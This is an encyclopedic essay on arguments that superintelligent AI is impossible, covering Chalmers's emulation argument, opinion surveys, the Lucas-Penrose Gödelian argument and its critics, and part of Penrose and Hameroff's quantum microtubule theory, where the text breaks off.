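# Arguments that superintelligent AI cannot be built

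## What the impossibility claim says and what it must refute

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial system that clearly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Most writers discuss when such a system might arrive or whether it would be dangerous. A smaller number of philosophers, mathematicians, physicists and cognitive scientists argue that nobody can ever build one. Some think that the mind is not physical, or that brains do something no computer can do. Others think that human engineers are not capable of building it, that people are already near the limit of what intelligence can achieve, or that "smarter than human" has no definite meaning.

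The dispute is only partly technical, so knowing how current AI systems work does not settle it. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) studied why some people expect AI to transform society and others doubt it. They identify three non-technical questions that divide the two camps, including whether non-biological intelligence is possible.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches human ability across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is a stronger notion. It goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. The philosopher David Chalmers sets a higher bar in *The Singularity* (2010), where he reserves the word for a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. An argument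 could show that superintelligence in Chalmers's sense is impossible without ruling out the weaker kind that Good described.

These definitions concern what a system can do, not whether it has experiences. A machine that could argue better than any lawyer and prove theorems better than any mathematician would qualify even if it felt nothing.

Several of the arguments depend on what computers can calculate. The standard model of computation is the Turing machine, an idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. Its head moves along an endless tape of squares. At each step, it reads one symbol, then follows a finite table of rules to write a symbol and move one square. A problem is computable if some Turing machine gives the right answer to every instance of it after finitely many steps. A Turing machine can carry out any program that a modern computer can run, given enough time.

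Some problems are not computable. The classic example is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a program H could do this, a programmer could use it to write a second program, D. D takes the text of a program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop when run on its own text. D then runs for ever if H predicts that the program would stop, and stops if H predicts that it would run for ever. When D is run on its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D. No program can therefore solve the halting problem.

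The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person could calculate by following fixed rules with pencil, paper and unlimited patience. Nobody can prove it, because it ties an informal idea to a formal one. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, quotes Turing's description of it as "between a theorem and a definition".

That thesis covers clerks who follow rules. It leaves open what a brain, a hurricane or a black hole might do. For those one needs the physical Church-Turing thesis, the conjecture that a universal computer (one that can run any program) can simulate any physical process to any desired precision. Some writers call it the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, after the physicist David Deutsch. Fox reaches a version of it in three steps:

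- Quantum mechanics, as far as anyone knows, underlies every physical system.
- A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system.
- An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, although the time it needs may grow exponentially.

If all three hold, no physical process computes anything that a Turing machine could not. The reasoning is only as secure as present physics, which still lacks an accepted theory of quantum gravity. The exponential running time in the last step also matters for what follows, because a process counts as computable even if simulating it would take longer than the Sun will last.

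### Three senses of "impossible"

A thing can be impossible in three ways. Its description may contradict itself, as that of the program H does, and then no discovery in physics or engineering could help anyone build it. Physical law may forbid it even though its description is consistent, as relativity forbids a signal faster than light. Or nobody could ever gather the resources or knowledge it would take. For example, when a letter burns, the smoke, ash and light arguably carry off enough information to determine every word, and no law forbids reconstructing the text, but nobody will ever do it.

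According to Fox, no machine, however intelligent, can transcend the laws of physics or compute a function that no Turing machine can compute. These limits count against superintelligence only if humans can do one of these things. The arguments from Gödel's theorem and from quantum physics are therefore meant to show that human thought goes beyond computation.

If intelligence comes from the brain's physical processes, then the laws of nature allow matter to be as intelligent as a person. Anyone who argues that these laws forbid superintelligence must therefore identify something they allow in neurons but forbid in artefacts, or something they forbid only above the human level. An argument that the necessary resources or knowledge are unobtainable avoids this difficulty, but it has to hold for every method anyone might try, including methods nobody has thought of yet.

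### The case for possibility

The case that an impossibility argument has to break rests on four premises.

1. Physical processes produce human intelligence.
2. A computer can reproduce whatever those processes contribute to behaviour.
3. People can obtain such a system in practice.
4. Human performance is not the maximum.

The conclusion is that people can build a superintelligence.

The physical Church-Turing thesis and the first premise together imply the second premise, but the second premise could be true even if the thesis is false. If some exotic process near a black hole turned out to be non-computable, that would not prevent a computer from simulating a brain unless brains use the same process. The second premise also covers only what the brain contributes to behaviour, so a computer need not copy details that don't affect what a person does.

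The best-known argument for human-level AI along these lines is Chalmers's emulation argument. Chalmers's list of *papers on AI and computation* records that his 2010 paper drew 26 commentaries, from Daniel Dennett, Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil among others. By emulation he means simulating a brain's internal processes in enough detail to replicate its approximate patterns of behaviour. The argument runs:

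- (i) The human brain is a machine.
- (ii) Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate it.
- (iii) If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
- (iv) So, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

By "machine", Chalmers means a complex system of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways. Every other organ appears to be one, and he sees no reason to think the brain is an exception. For step (ii), he relies on the claim that computers can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely, and on scientists' steadily growing ability to understand and simulate biological systems. Step (iii) is nearly true by definition, because he measures intelligence by behaviour. "Before long" means within centuries. "Defeaters" are whatever stops people from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban.

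Chalmers forecasts that superintelligent AI will be built, but the case for possibility only has to show that it could be. If people were able to build it and chose never to, what Chalmers forecasts would not happen, but superintelligence would still be possible.

Chalmers's second argument for the third premise is from evolution and doesn't depend on brain scanning. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should in principle be able to produce it much faster. A critic can answer that evolution needed extraordinary luck, or a history too complex for anyone to repeat. Chalmers grants that these replies are available and claims only a prima facie case. The argument still matters to the dispute because it makes emulation one route among several. He also lists machine learning, artificial evolution and direct programming, and doubts only the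 last. These routes would remain open even if someone proved that nobody can emulate a brain.

Emulation also doesn't show that superintelligence can be built, because even a perfect copy of a human brain would have only human intelligence. Chalmers therefore adds a separate step, which depends on an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, whereas a learning algorithm probably is, since its designers can refine it and train it for longer.

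This exposes a gap in the fourth premise as stated. Human performance might fall short of the maximum even if there is no feasible way to surpass humans. Chalmers considers the possibilities that humans are as intelligent as any system could be, that they sit on a local peak with no easy path to anything higher, and that their ability to create intelligence stops at exactly the human level. He finds none of these very plausible in advance, though he offers little argument against them. The conclusion follows only if the fourth premise means that machines can actually get past the human level.

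### Where the objections attach

The objections attack the argument at different points, and they also differ in the kind of impossibility they would establish.

| Objection | What it denies | Kind of impossibility |
|---|---|---|
| The mind is not physical (dualism) | Premise 1 | Physical law, if no one can build or imitate the non-physical part |
| Gödel's theorem shows that minds surpass machines | Premise 2 | Contradiction, for computers |
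| Brains use non-computable quantum processes | Premise 2 | Physical law, for computers |
| Only living or conscious beings can be intelligent | Premise 2 | Physical law, for anything without the right biology |
| Brains are too complex to model | Premise 3 | Unobtainable knowledge |
| Learning human intelligence is computationally too hard | Premise 3 | Unobtainable resources |
| Humans cannot explain certain key faculties | Premise 3 | Unobtainable knowledge |
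| Humans are already at or near the ceiling | Premise 4 | Physical law or mathematics |
| "Smarter than human" is incoherent | That the conclusion has a definite meaning | Contradiction, or no definite claim to assess |

Even a sound objection to the second premise may not rule out superintelligence. Chalmers points out that superintelligence doesn't by definition require a conventional computer, or any computer. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain uses non-algorithmic quantum processes, but he accepts that it is still a mechanical system. If he is right, engineers might one day build devices that use the same processes.

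Some defenders of the claim that only living or conscious beings can be intelligent use "intelligent" to mean something other than capable. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argue that a system could behave exactly as a person does and still lack a mind. Chalmers disagrees, but he avoids the dispute by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. A critic who accepts that measure has to show that lacking biology or experience would change what a machine can do.

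Chalmers regards dualism as the most important resistance remaining after these replies. The kind that threatens the argument holds that non-physical processes affect behaviour and that no machine could reproduce their effects. He sees little evidence for this kind but does not treat the matter as entirely settled, and he has some sympathy with other forms of dualism about consciousness.

Earlier versions of most of these objections appear in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a questioner who exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person can tell which is which. He then answered nine objections. The theological objection, that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, is a form of dualism. The mathematical objection is the argument from Gödel's theorem. The argument from consciousness,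 that a machine has not really written a sonnet unless it felt something while writing, leads to the later claims about living and conscious beings.

Lady Lovelace's objection is named after the nineteenth-century mathematician who wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not originate anything. Its modern version is the claim that machines cannot be creative. The argument from informality, that no set of rules could tell a person what to do in every circumstance, reappears in the work of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Few academics have taken up two of Turing's nine objections. One is the wish that machines should not think because the consequences would be dreadful, and the other is an appeal to telepathy, which Turing took seriously.

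The argument from continuity in the nervous system holds that no computer can copy a brain's behaviour, because a computer moves between separate states, while in a brain a tiny difference in one nerve impulse may make a large difference later. Turing's reply, which still matters, uses the example of the differential analyser, an analogue calculating machine whose output also varies continuously. A digital computer could not predict the exact answer the analyser would give if asked for the value of pi. But it could pick at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with suitable probabilities, and a questioner would have trouble telling the two machines apart. The computer only has to reproduce the typical range of behaviour, and Chalmers's definition of emulation also requires only "approximate patterns".

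Turing's remaining heading, "various disabilities", covers claims that a machine will never do some particular thing, such as fall in love or learn from experience. These claims have a poor record. Fox recalls confident statements that no machine would ever invent logical proofs or beat a 9-dan professional at Go, and machines have since done both. Those failures are a reason to distrust similar claims made without an argument, but they do not refute a claim that comes with a proof.

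Turing's list includes neither the argument from computational hardness, whose mathematics came later, nor the argument from a human ceiling, since he was asking whether machines could match people. He conceded that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his own view.

### How many people think it impossible

Pollsters have mostly asked about human-level AI, so their figures don't count the people who think AGI is possible but superintelligence is not. In a March 2023 poll of 2,003 UK adults by the British firm Public First, 13% said an AI could never be as smart as a human (Dupont, Wride and Ali, 2023, *What does the public think about AI?*). A secondary summary of the same poll gives 11% for a slightly different belief, that human-level AI will never arrive. Some of the 13% may have been thinking about experience more than capability, since the most common answer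 to what an AI would have to do to be as smart as a human, at 49%, was that it would have to feel emotions.

Researchers have sounded more doubtful in at least one sample. Gates (2022) spoke to 97 AI researchers for *Interviews*, 92 of them chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences. Gates asked whether very general systems, perhaps capable of replacing all current human jobs, would ever exist. About 75% said at some point in the conversation that they would, and 22% said only that they would not. Nine people said both. The doubters' most common reason was that they could not see it happening based on current progress. That is a judgement about the methods of early 2022, and a person can hold it without believing that any law or theorem rules such systems out.

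Some press coverage has conflated the two claims. In a 2025 survey of 475 respondents by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* kept the qualification about scaling, but the headline of Ticong's *Billions of Dollars Wasted?* omitted it and described 76% of researchers as considering AGI "unrealistic".

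Other questionnaires leave no way to answer for people who doubt that very capable AI will ever be built. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complaining that some survey questions assume people will eventually build it, which not every researcher takes for granted.

The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey of a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panel members estimated the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on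 at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both answered 80%. Assuming the panel does reach that agreement, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

The other 20% is not a measure of belief in impossibility. For any date T,

P(no AGI by T) = P(AGI is impossible) + P(AGI is possible but does not arrive by T).

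An expert who gives the outcome an 80% chance by 2100 can consistently give at most a 20% chance that it is impossible. That 20% must also cover everything else that might prevent it by then, such as war, regulation, high running costs, slow research, or a panel that cannot agree. The expert could still believe that AI cannot surpass the best humans, because a system can beat the 90th-percentile professional without beating the best.

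A forecast for a near date is weaker evidence of whether the forecaster thinks AGI is possible than a forecast for a distant one. In 2022 the same institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters. According to the account Hadshar wrote with the institute, the superforecasters put the chance of AGI at 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. Someone who saw only the 2030 figure might have concluded that they thought AGI could not be built. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat more than one-half.

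## The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of rules that a computer could follow yields every truth about whole numbers. Others, most famously the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, have inferred that human thought goes beyond computation, because people seem able to recognise truths that any given set of rules misses. If they are right, a computer cannot reproduce everything the brain contributes to behaviour, and the second premise of the case for possibility is false. Most philosophers and logicians are unconvinced but disagree about what is wrong with the argument, as *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) notes.

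### The incompleteness theorems

Both of Gödel's theorems are about formal systems. A formal system has a language, a set of axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones, all precise enough that a computer can check any proof. A computer can therefore list every provable sentence by working through all possible proofs in order of length. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if it proves only true sentences.

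Let F be a consistent formal system that can do ordinary arithmetic. Gödel built a sentence G(F), in the language of F, that is true exactly when F contains no proof of it. The construction has three stages:

1. Assign a number to every formula and every proof, much as a computer stores text as digits. Checking a proof then amounts to a calculation.
2. Write an arithmetical formula Prov(x) that is true exactly when x is the number of a sentence with a proof in F.
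3. Define an operation, diag, that takes the number of a formula with a blank in it and gives the number of the sentence that results from filling the blank with the formula's own number. Let c be the number of the formula "not Prov(diag(x))", and fill its blank with c.

The result is the sentence "not Prov(diag(c))". The definition of diag makes diag(c) the number of this sentence, so the sentence is true exactly when it has no proof in F.

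Suppose F did contain a proof of G(F). F could then confirm by calculation that the proof exists, which amounts to proving that G(F) is false, and F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it contains no proof of G(F), and G(F) is therefore true. This is the first incompleteness theorem. (Under a slightly stronger assumption than consistency, F cannot disprove G(F) either.)

The second theorem follows from the first. The reasoning in the last paragraph is simple enough to carry out inside F, so F can prove "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G(F), which is impossible if F is consistent. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. A person also can't learn from Gödel's reasoning alone that G(F) is true, because the person must first know that F is consistent.

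### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, set out to show that no machine can be a complete model of the mind. His argument runs:

1. A machine has a finite number of kinds of operation and of built-in assumptions, so anyone with enough paper and patience could write it out as a formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, that system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
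3. A person who follows Gödel's proof can see that the sentence is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot.
5. The same holds for every machine, so no machine can do everything a mind can do.

Lucas compares the dispute to a game. His opponent, the mechanist, names a specific machine and claims that it matches the mind, and Lucas then finds the machine's Gödel sentence. The mechanist can add that sentence to the machine's axioms, but the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence. The mechanist can also program the machine to keep adding Gödel sentences forever, but that infinite list still comes from a finite rule, so Gödel's construction applies again.

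Turing had anticipated the argument and objected that a person who defeats one machine has not defeated all machines, since another could answer the question that the first could not. Lucas replies that he doesn't need to beat them all at once, because the mechanist claims that one particular machine is equal to the mind, and a single failure refutes that claim. This is a fair answer to Turing, but it relies on the third step, that a person can always see that the machine's Gödel sentence is true.

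### Penrose's two arguments

Penrose took up the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and developed it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He states it in terms of programs that never stop. Stapp's *Is Mental Process Non-Computable?* sets out the steps. Suppose all the programs that take a single whole number as input are numbered, and let C_q(n) be program q running on the number n. Let A be a sound procedure for recognising programs that never stop, so that A(q, n) stops only if C_q(n) never stops.

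Now give A the same number twice. A(n, n) depends on only one number, so it is itself one of the programs on the list, say number k:

A(n, n) = C_k(n), and therefore A(k, k) = C_k(k).

If C_k(k) stopped, then A(k, k) would stop too, since they are the same computation. But A(k, k) stops only if C_k(k) never stops, which is a contradiction. So C_k(k) never stops. Anyone who knows that A is sound therefore knows this, but A cannot establish it.

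Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not discover truths by a procedure they could know to be sound. Someone who thinks the mind is a computer can still say that its procedure is unsound, or that it is sound but people cannot know this. Penrose tries to rule out the second option. He argues that if a formal system F captures a mathematician's reasoning, the mathematician can see that each axiom of F is true and each rule is valid, because nobody reasons by rules that seem fundamentally dubious. On this argument, the mathematician can know that F is sound.

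*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a second argument, which most reviewers overlooked. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, considers it much the better of the two. Penrose (1996) restates it, using "I am F" as shorthand for "F contains every method of mathematical proof available to humans". A mathematician who is shown a system F reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
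3. Let F′ be F with the added assumption "I am F". Adding a true statement to a sound system leaves it sound, so F′ is sound too.
4. G(F′) is therefore true, and F′ contains no proof of it.
5. But I have just derived G(F′) from the assumption that I am F, and F′ is supposed to contain whatever I can derive from that assumption.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

The mathematician supposes "I am F" and is confident in her own reasoning, so she concludes that F is sound. She doesn't have to inspect F's rules to judge whether they are valid.

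### Knowing that the machine is consistent

The oldest reply is to Lucas's third step. Gödel's proof shows only that if the machine is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and the machine can prove that conditional too. To do better than the machine, a person must know that it is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection against Ernest Nagel and James Newman, who had made a similar argument before Lucas.

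People do know that some formal systems are consistent. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) restates the argument in terms of the second theorem, on the ground that insightful people can intuit the consistency of many formal systems. But the argument needs people to recognise the consistency of the particular system that matches a human mind, and they cannot always do this even for small systems. One example is ordinary arithmetic with Goldbach's conjecture added as an axiom. The conjecture, long unsolved, claims that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is false, arithmetic can verify a counterexample, so the system is inconsistent. If it is true, all the axioms are true, so the system is consistent. Nobody can see that this system is consistent without first settling the conjecture.

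Lucas accepts that there is no absolute proof of a machine's consistency. But he argues that people must assume their own consistency to think at all, and that they can support this assumption with informal arguments. If the machine is equal to the person, as the mechanist claims, then a consistent person implies a consistent machine.

### Being a machine without knowing which one

That answer requires a person to know which machine she is. As Chalmers sets out the inference, we know that we are sound and that F captures our reasoning, so we know that F is sound. He finds it implausible that we know F captures our reasoning. Perhaps each person is a computer that cannot work out by its own reasoning which computer it is. Paul Benacerraf reached a similar conclusion in a 1967 critique of Lucas. Gödel himself had described the possibility that the mind is a finite machine "unable to understand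 completely its own functioning" (quoted in *The Code of Mathematics*, 2018).

Neuroscientists might one day discover from brain scans that a certain program captures a person's reasoning. Chalmers replies that this would not help Penrose, because the person would have learned it from outside evidence, and Gödel's theorem does not stop a system from learning about its own consistency that way. A contradiction would arise only if the person could work it out by pure reasoning, and nobody can discover their own program by introspection.

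Penrose tries to get round this difficulty by claiming that a mathematician could check the axioms and rules of F one by one. But F might be a program that simulates a whole brain, taking in a statement and eventually outputting yes or no. Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules that give the same results, but Chalmers points out that these "rules" may be as complicated as the program. A person could rely on such a rule all her life and still be unable to tell whether it was valid when she saw it written down.

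### Human error

Putnam also suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines. In standard logic an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its Gödel sentence, so Lucas could not point to a true sentence that the system fails to prove. Lucas answers that human contradictions are more like malfunctions than part of the design, because people drop a contradiction once they notice it and are not willing to assert just anything. He also considers an inconsistent machine that avoids stating contradictions, for example by rejecting the longer of any two conflicting proofs. He thinks such a machine is too arbitrary to be a model of reasoning, because it would accept a rule on one occasion and refuse it on another.

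Penrose instead answers that the "I" in his argument is an idealised mathematician. Idealising removes slips of attention, but mathematicians have also made mistakes of principle. Naive set theory, which holds that any condition defines a set, seemed obvious until it turned out to be contradictory. *Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) argues that mathematicians choose their axioms by a fallible, informal process, and that nothing in the theorem prevents a machine from doing the same.

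Chalmers notes that if Penrose's argument failed only because humans make errors, people's ability to recognise Gödel sentences would depend on their reasoning being unsound, and no sound machine could duplicate it. He finds this implausible and looks for a deeper mistake.

### Trusting one's own reasoning

Chalmers finds the flaw in the premise that people know they are sound, which leads to a contradiction even without the assumption that the reasoner is a computer. He credits much of this reply to Daryl McCullough, another commentator on Penrose's book. The argument concerns a reasoner who can do arithmetic, draw simple inferences and notice its own beliefs, and who is certain that it never believes a contradiction. Using the diagonalization function diag, the reasoner can form a sentence S that is true exactly when the reasoner does not believe S.

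1. The reasoner works out that if it believed S, it would also believe that it believed S. But S implies that it doesn't, so it would believe a contradiction.
2. It is certain that it never believes a contradiction, so it concludes that it does not believe S.
3. That is exactly the condition under which S is true, so it concludes that S is true.
4. It now believes S, and by step 1 it believes a contradiction.

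The same problem would arise for a person, or for a mind with non-computable powers, so it doesn't depend on the reasoner being a machine. According to Chalmers, Penrose derives a contradiction from two assumptions, that the mathematician is F and that she knows she is sound, and then rejects the first when he should reject the second.

Penrose replies that the reasoner reaches a contradiction only because it can hold beliefs about anything. He restricts the argument to P-sentences, his term for claims that a particular Turing machine never halts. He imagines a reasoner, B, that gives the right answer about every P-sentence and asserts nothing else. B can privately believe that all its answers are correct without contradiction, because the sentence S for B is not a P-sentence.

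But S falls outside the restriction because B is not a computer. If the reasoner is a computer whose program is known, the claim that it never contradicts itself is a P-sentence, as Penrose says of G(F). Such a reasoner would contradict itself if it were certain of its own consistency, even under the restriction. The argument therefore implies that either the mathematician is not a computer, or she is wrong to trust everything she would derive from supposing "I am F". Penrose thinks the second option is absurd because the point of a proof is to produce belief. But trusting ordinary proofs does not commit anyone to trusting every conclusion they might draw from a complete description of themselves.

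In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, Feferman (1995) also found technical errors in Penrose's book, including a confusion about a property stronger than consistency. Penrose accepted the corrections, which do not affect the main argument.

### A defence that does without Gödel's theorem

In *Non-computability of human intelligence*, Savelyev (2018) tries to reach Penrose's conclusion from a weaker assumption. He imagines a person sealed in a room with a very fast computer. An experimenter asks for a whole number and supplies the code of a program that she claims computes the answer the person and the computer will give. The person goes free if the answer proves her wrong.

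A person who tries to prove the program wrong by running it, waiting for its prediction x, and answering x + 1 might wait forever. An accurate program has to reproduce everything that happens in the room, including the person running the program, so the run might never finish.

Savelyev therefore requires the program to also match how long the person takes. The person reasons that waiting for the full prediction is useless, so he runs only the part that predicts what he will do once he gives up waiting. If it produces a number within about a second, he adds one and answers. If it doesn't, he answers at once, far sooner than the program's timing allows. If the computer in the room is ten billion times faster than one that would simulate his thinking at normal speed, any answer within a century proves the experimenter wrong.

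The theorem is that a person who is "sane" and computable in this sense cannot also be sound. Soundness here means only that, if the experimenter's description is correct, the computation the person chooses to run is equivalent to the program's prediction. A sane person answers whenever he knows how to refute the experimenter, answers x + 1 if he learns that the prediction is x, and asserts that he is sound.

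One can test the soundness assumption by putting a robot in the room. The robot is computable by construction. If it meets the conditions for sanity, the theorem implies that it is unsound, even though it reasons as the person does and asserts its own soundness just as firmly. The person's confidence is therefore no evidence that he differs from the robot. Savelyev defends the assumption on the grounds that people trust mathematics with their lives. But they trust results that many others have checked, and that trust gives little support to one person's reasoning about a complete description of himself. Savelyev grants that a critic can instead read the theorem as showing that no sane person is sound.

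### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture he argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole numbers that no human mind could ever solve, or both. These are Diophantine problems, which ask about the whole-number solutions of equations such as x³ + y³ + z³ = 42. If a machine could list everything an idealised mathematician could ever prove, and the list were consistent, the first theorem would supply a question the mathematician could never settle. Gödel doubted that such unsolvable problems exist, so he favoured the first alternative, but he didn't claim to have proved it.

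The philosopher Peter Koellner examined the disjunction in two papers in 2018, using explicit principles for truth, for provability by machine, and for what an idealised mind can know. These principles are enough to prove the disjunction, but not to prove that the mind surpasses every machine. He established this limit using results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson, who had shown that standard principles about knowledge are consistent with the knower being a machine. Carlson showed that the knower can even know that it is some machine, as long as it does not know which. His result gives mathematical support to the reply that people may be machines without being able to tell which machines they are. In the second paper, Koellner concludes that the "I am F" argument, which needs a concept of truth that applies to statements about truth itself, also fails.

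The disjunction still depends on what "idealised" means. Real mathematicians make claims and later withdraw them. Lucas had considered a machine that does this, adding unproved statements such as Goldbach's conjecture to its axioms and dropping them if they lead to contradictions. He thought Gödel's method would defeat it like any other machine. But the statements such a machine eventually settles on may form a set that no machine can list, and Gödel's original theorems do not cover such sets.

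Savelyev (2022), in *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems*, proves versions of Gödel's theorem and applies them to the arithmetical statements that humanity would permanently accept if it went on for ever. He assumes that these statements include standard arithmetic and satisfy a condition somewhat stronger than consistency. Under these assumptions, either the human brain contains processes that no Turing machine can reproduce, or there is a true statement of arithmetic that humanity will never prove. This holds even if people occasionally make mistakes, as long as they eventually correct them.

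The 2018 paper claimed to show that the mind is non-computable, but this one does not. Savelyev now says that an argument like Penrose's must contain an error somewhere, because a computer could carry out each of its steps. He concludes that someone who insists that the mind is computable should accept an absolute limit on human reason. Such a limit would not prevent superintelligence, since a machine could have the same limit and still outperform people.

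### What would follow if the argument succeeded

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains that if Lucas is right, nobody can build a computer with all the cognitive abilities of a human. But a superintelligence need not have every human ability. Lucas writes that a machine might do much better than a human mind "in nearly all respects", and he calls the question it cannot answer niggling, even trivial. His argument is therefore not refuted when computers succeed in ordinary mathematics.

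A recent theorem suggests how narrow the gap would be. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider an AI system A that may decline to answer a question. They call A accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. They then describe a program much like D in the halting problem proof. It runs for ever if A says that it always stops, and otherwise stops at once. In the simplest case, where A always finishes its work, an accurate A cannot say that the program always stops, because that answer would make the program run for ever. The program therefore stops, and people who trust A can prove this even though A cannot say it.

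Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that an accurate and trusted system cannot be "human-level", which they define as able to solve every instance that a human can provably solve. That is a far stricter standard than outperforming humans at nearly all tasks. They do not claim to separate humans from all AI systems. Their proof doesn't depend on anything unique to humans, so a second AI system that assumed the first was accurate could also prove that the program stops.

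The argument also concerns an idealised mathematician with unlimited time and memory. A real mathematician writes down a finite number of theorems in a lifetime, and a computer could in principle store them all. Stapp observes that a brain handles only numbers within certain bounds, whereas Gödel's proof needs infinitely many. No living person could write out the Gödel sentence of a system as complicated as a brain and check that it was true. A machine could therefore surpass every mathematician who has ever lived even if no computer could match the idealised one.

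Finally, the argument applies only to computers. Savelyev says his conclusion leaves room for artificial intelligence that is not Turing computable. Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, sees no need for non-computable devices, because the part of the world that matters to humans seems to be mainly computable. Lucas allows that people might one day build a system of valves and relays so complex that it could answer its own Gödel question. He would call it a mind, not a machine, but it could still be an artificial superintelligence.

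## The argument from quantum processes in the brain

If the argument from Gödel's theorem were sound, it would show that something in the brain is non-computable, but not what it is. Penrose looked for it in quantum mechanics. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he developed the theory of orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), which specifies a structure inside neurons and a physical process that he thinks no computer can simulate. If the theory is right, the second premise of the case for possibility is false for computers.

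Discussions of the theory often conflate the claim that brains use quantum effects with the claim that these effects do something no computer can do. The impossibility argument depends on the second claim, but nearly all the evidence concerns the first.

### Why quantum effects are not enough

Quantum effects occur in living things. *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, by Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, points out that the retina can detect individual photons, and *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) cites research on photosynthesis and on how birds sense magnetic fields. A bolder proposal is that the brain is a quantum computer, which uses superposition, where a physical system is in a combination of several states at once, such as two different positions.

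Fox's argument for the physical Church-Turing thesis implies that even if the brain were a quantum computer, it would compute nothing that a Turing machine could not. Describing the state of n qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, takes 2ⁿ numbers. Each step of a quantum program changes those numbers by a fixed rule of arithmetic, which an ordinary computer can follow to any desired precision. The difficulty is that 300 qubits require about 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer can therefore be far faster on some problems, such as finding the prime factors of very large numbers, for which nobody knows a fast classical method. But a Turing machine would eventually get the same answers, so neither kind of machine can solve the halting problem.

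Quantum measurements also have random outcomes. An ordinary computer can calculate the probability of each outcome and use random numbers to choose one. As in Turing's reply about the differential analyser, the computer doesn't have to predict what a particular brain will do next.

Ma and Wang suggest that quantum mechanisms in the brain may give it computational capacities beyond those of Turing machines. Under known quantum mechanics, these mechanisms would not provide such capacities. Stapp describes how a computer would simulate a brain under classical or quantum laws. It would solve the equations approximately in small steps, each needing only finite arithmetic.

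If brains were quantum computers, simulating one on ordinary hardware might take too much time or computing power to be practical. Engineers could avoid this problem by using quantum computers. Hagan and colleagues, who defend Orch OR, describe technological quantum computing as feasible because error-correcting codes can protect it from disturbance.

### Orchestrated objective reduction

Penrose and Hameroff's theory goes beyond quantum computing. It has five steps.

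1. Neurons contain microtubules, hollow cylinders about 24 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape. Their walls consist of 13 columns of a protein called tubulin, which can switch between different shapes.
2. Tubulin molecules enter a superposition of two shapes, in which their atomic nuclei are in slightly different places. Many tubulins share this state and together carry out a quantum computation.
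3. Mass curves spacetime, so a superposition of two arrangements of mass is also a superposition of two curvatures. Penrose argues that such a state is unstable and that after a certain time it collapses by itself into one arrangement. This is "objective reduction", because it needs no observer.
4. Processes in the neuron "orchestrate" the superposition before it collapses, and the shapes left afterwards influence how the neuron fires. Each collapse is also supposed to be a moment of conscious experience.
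5. In standard quantum theory the outcome of a collapse is random. Penrose proposes that here it follows a non-computable law, which gives human understanding its advantage over machines.

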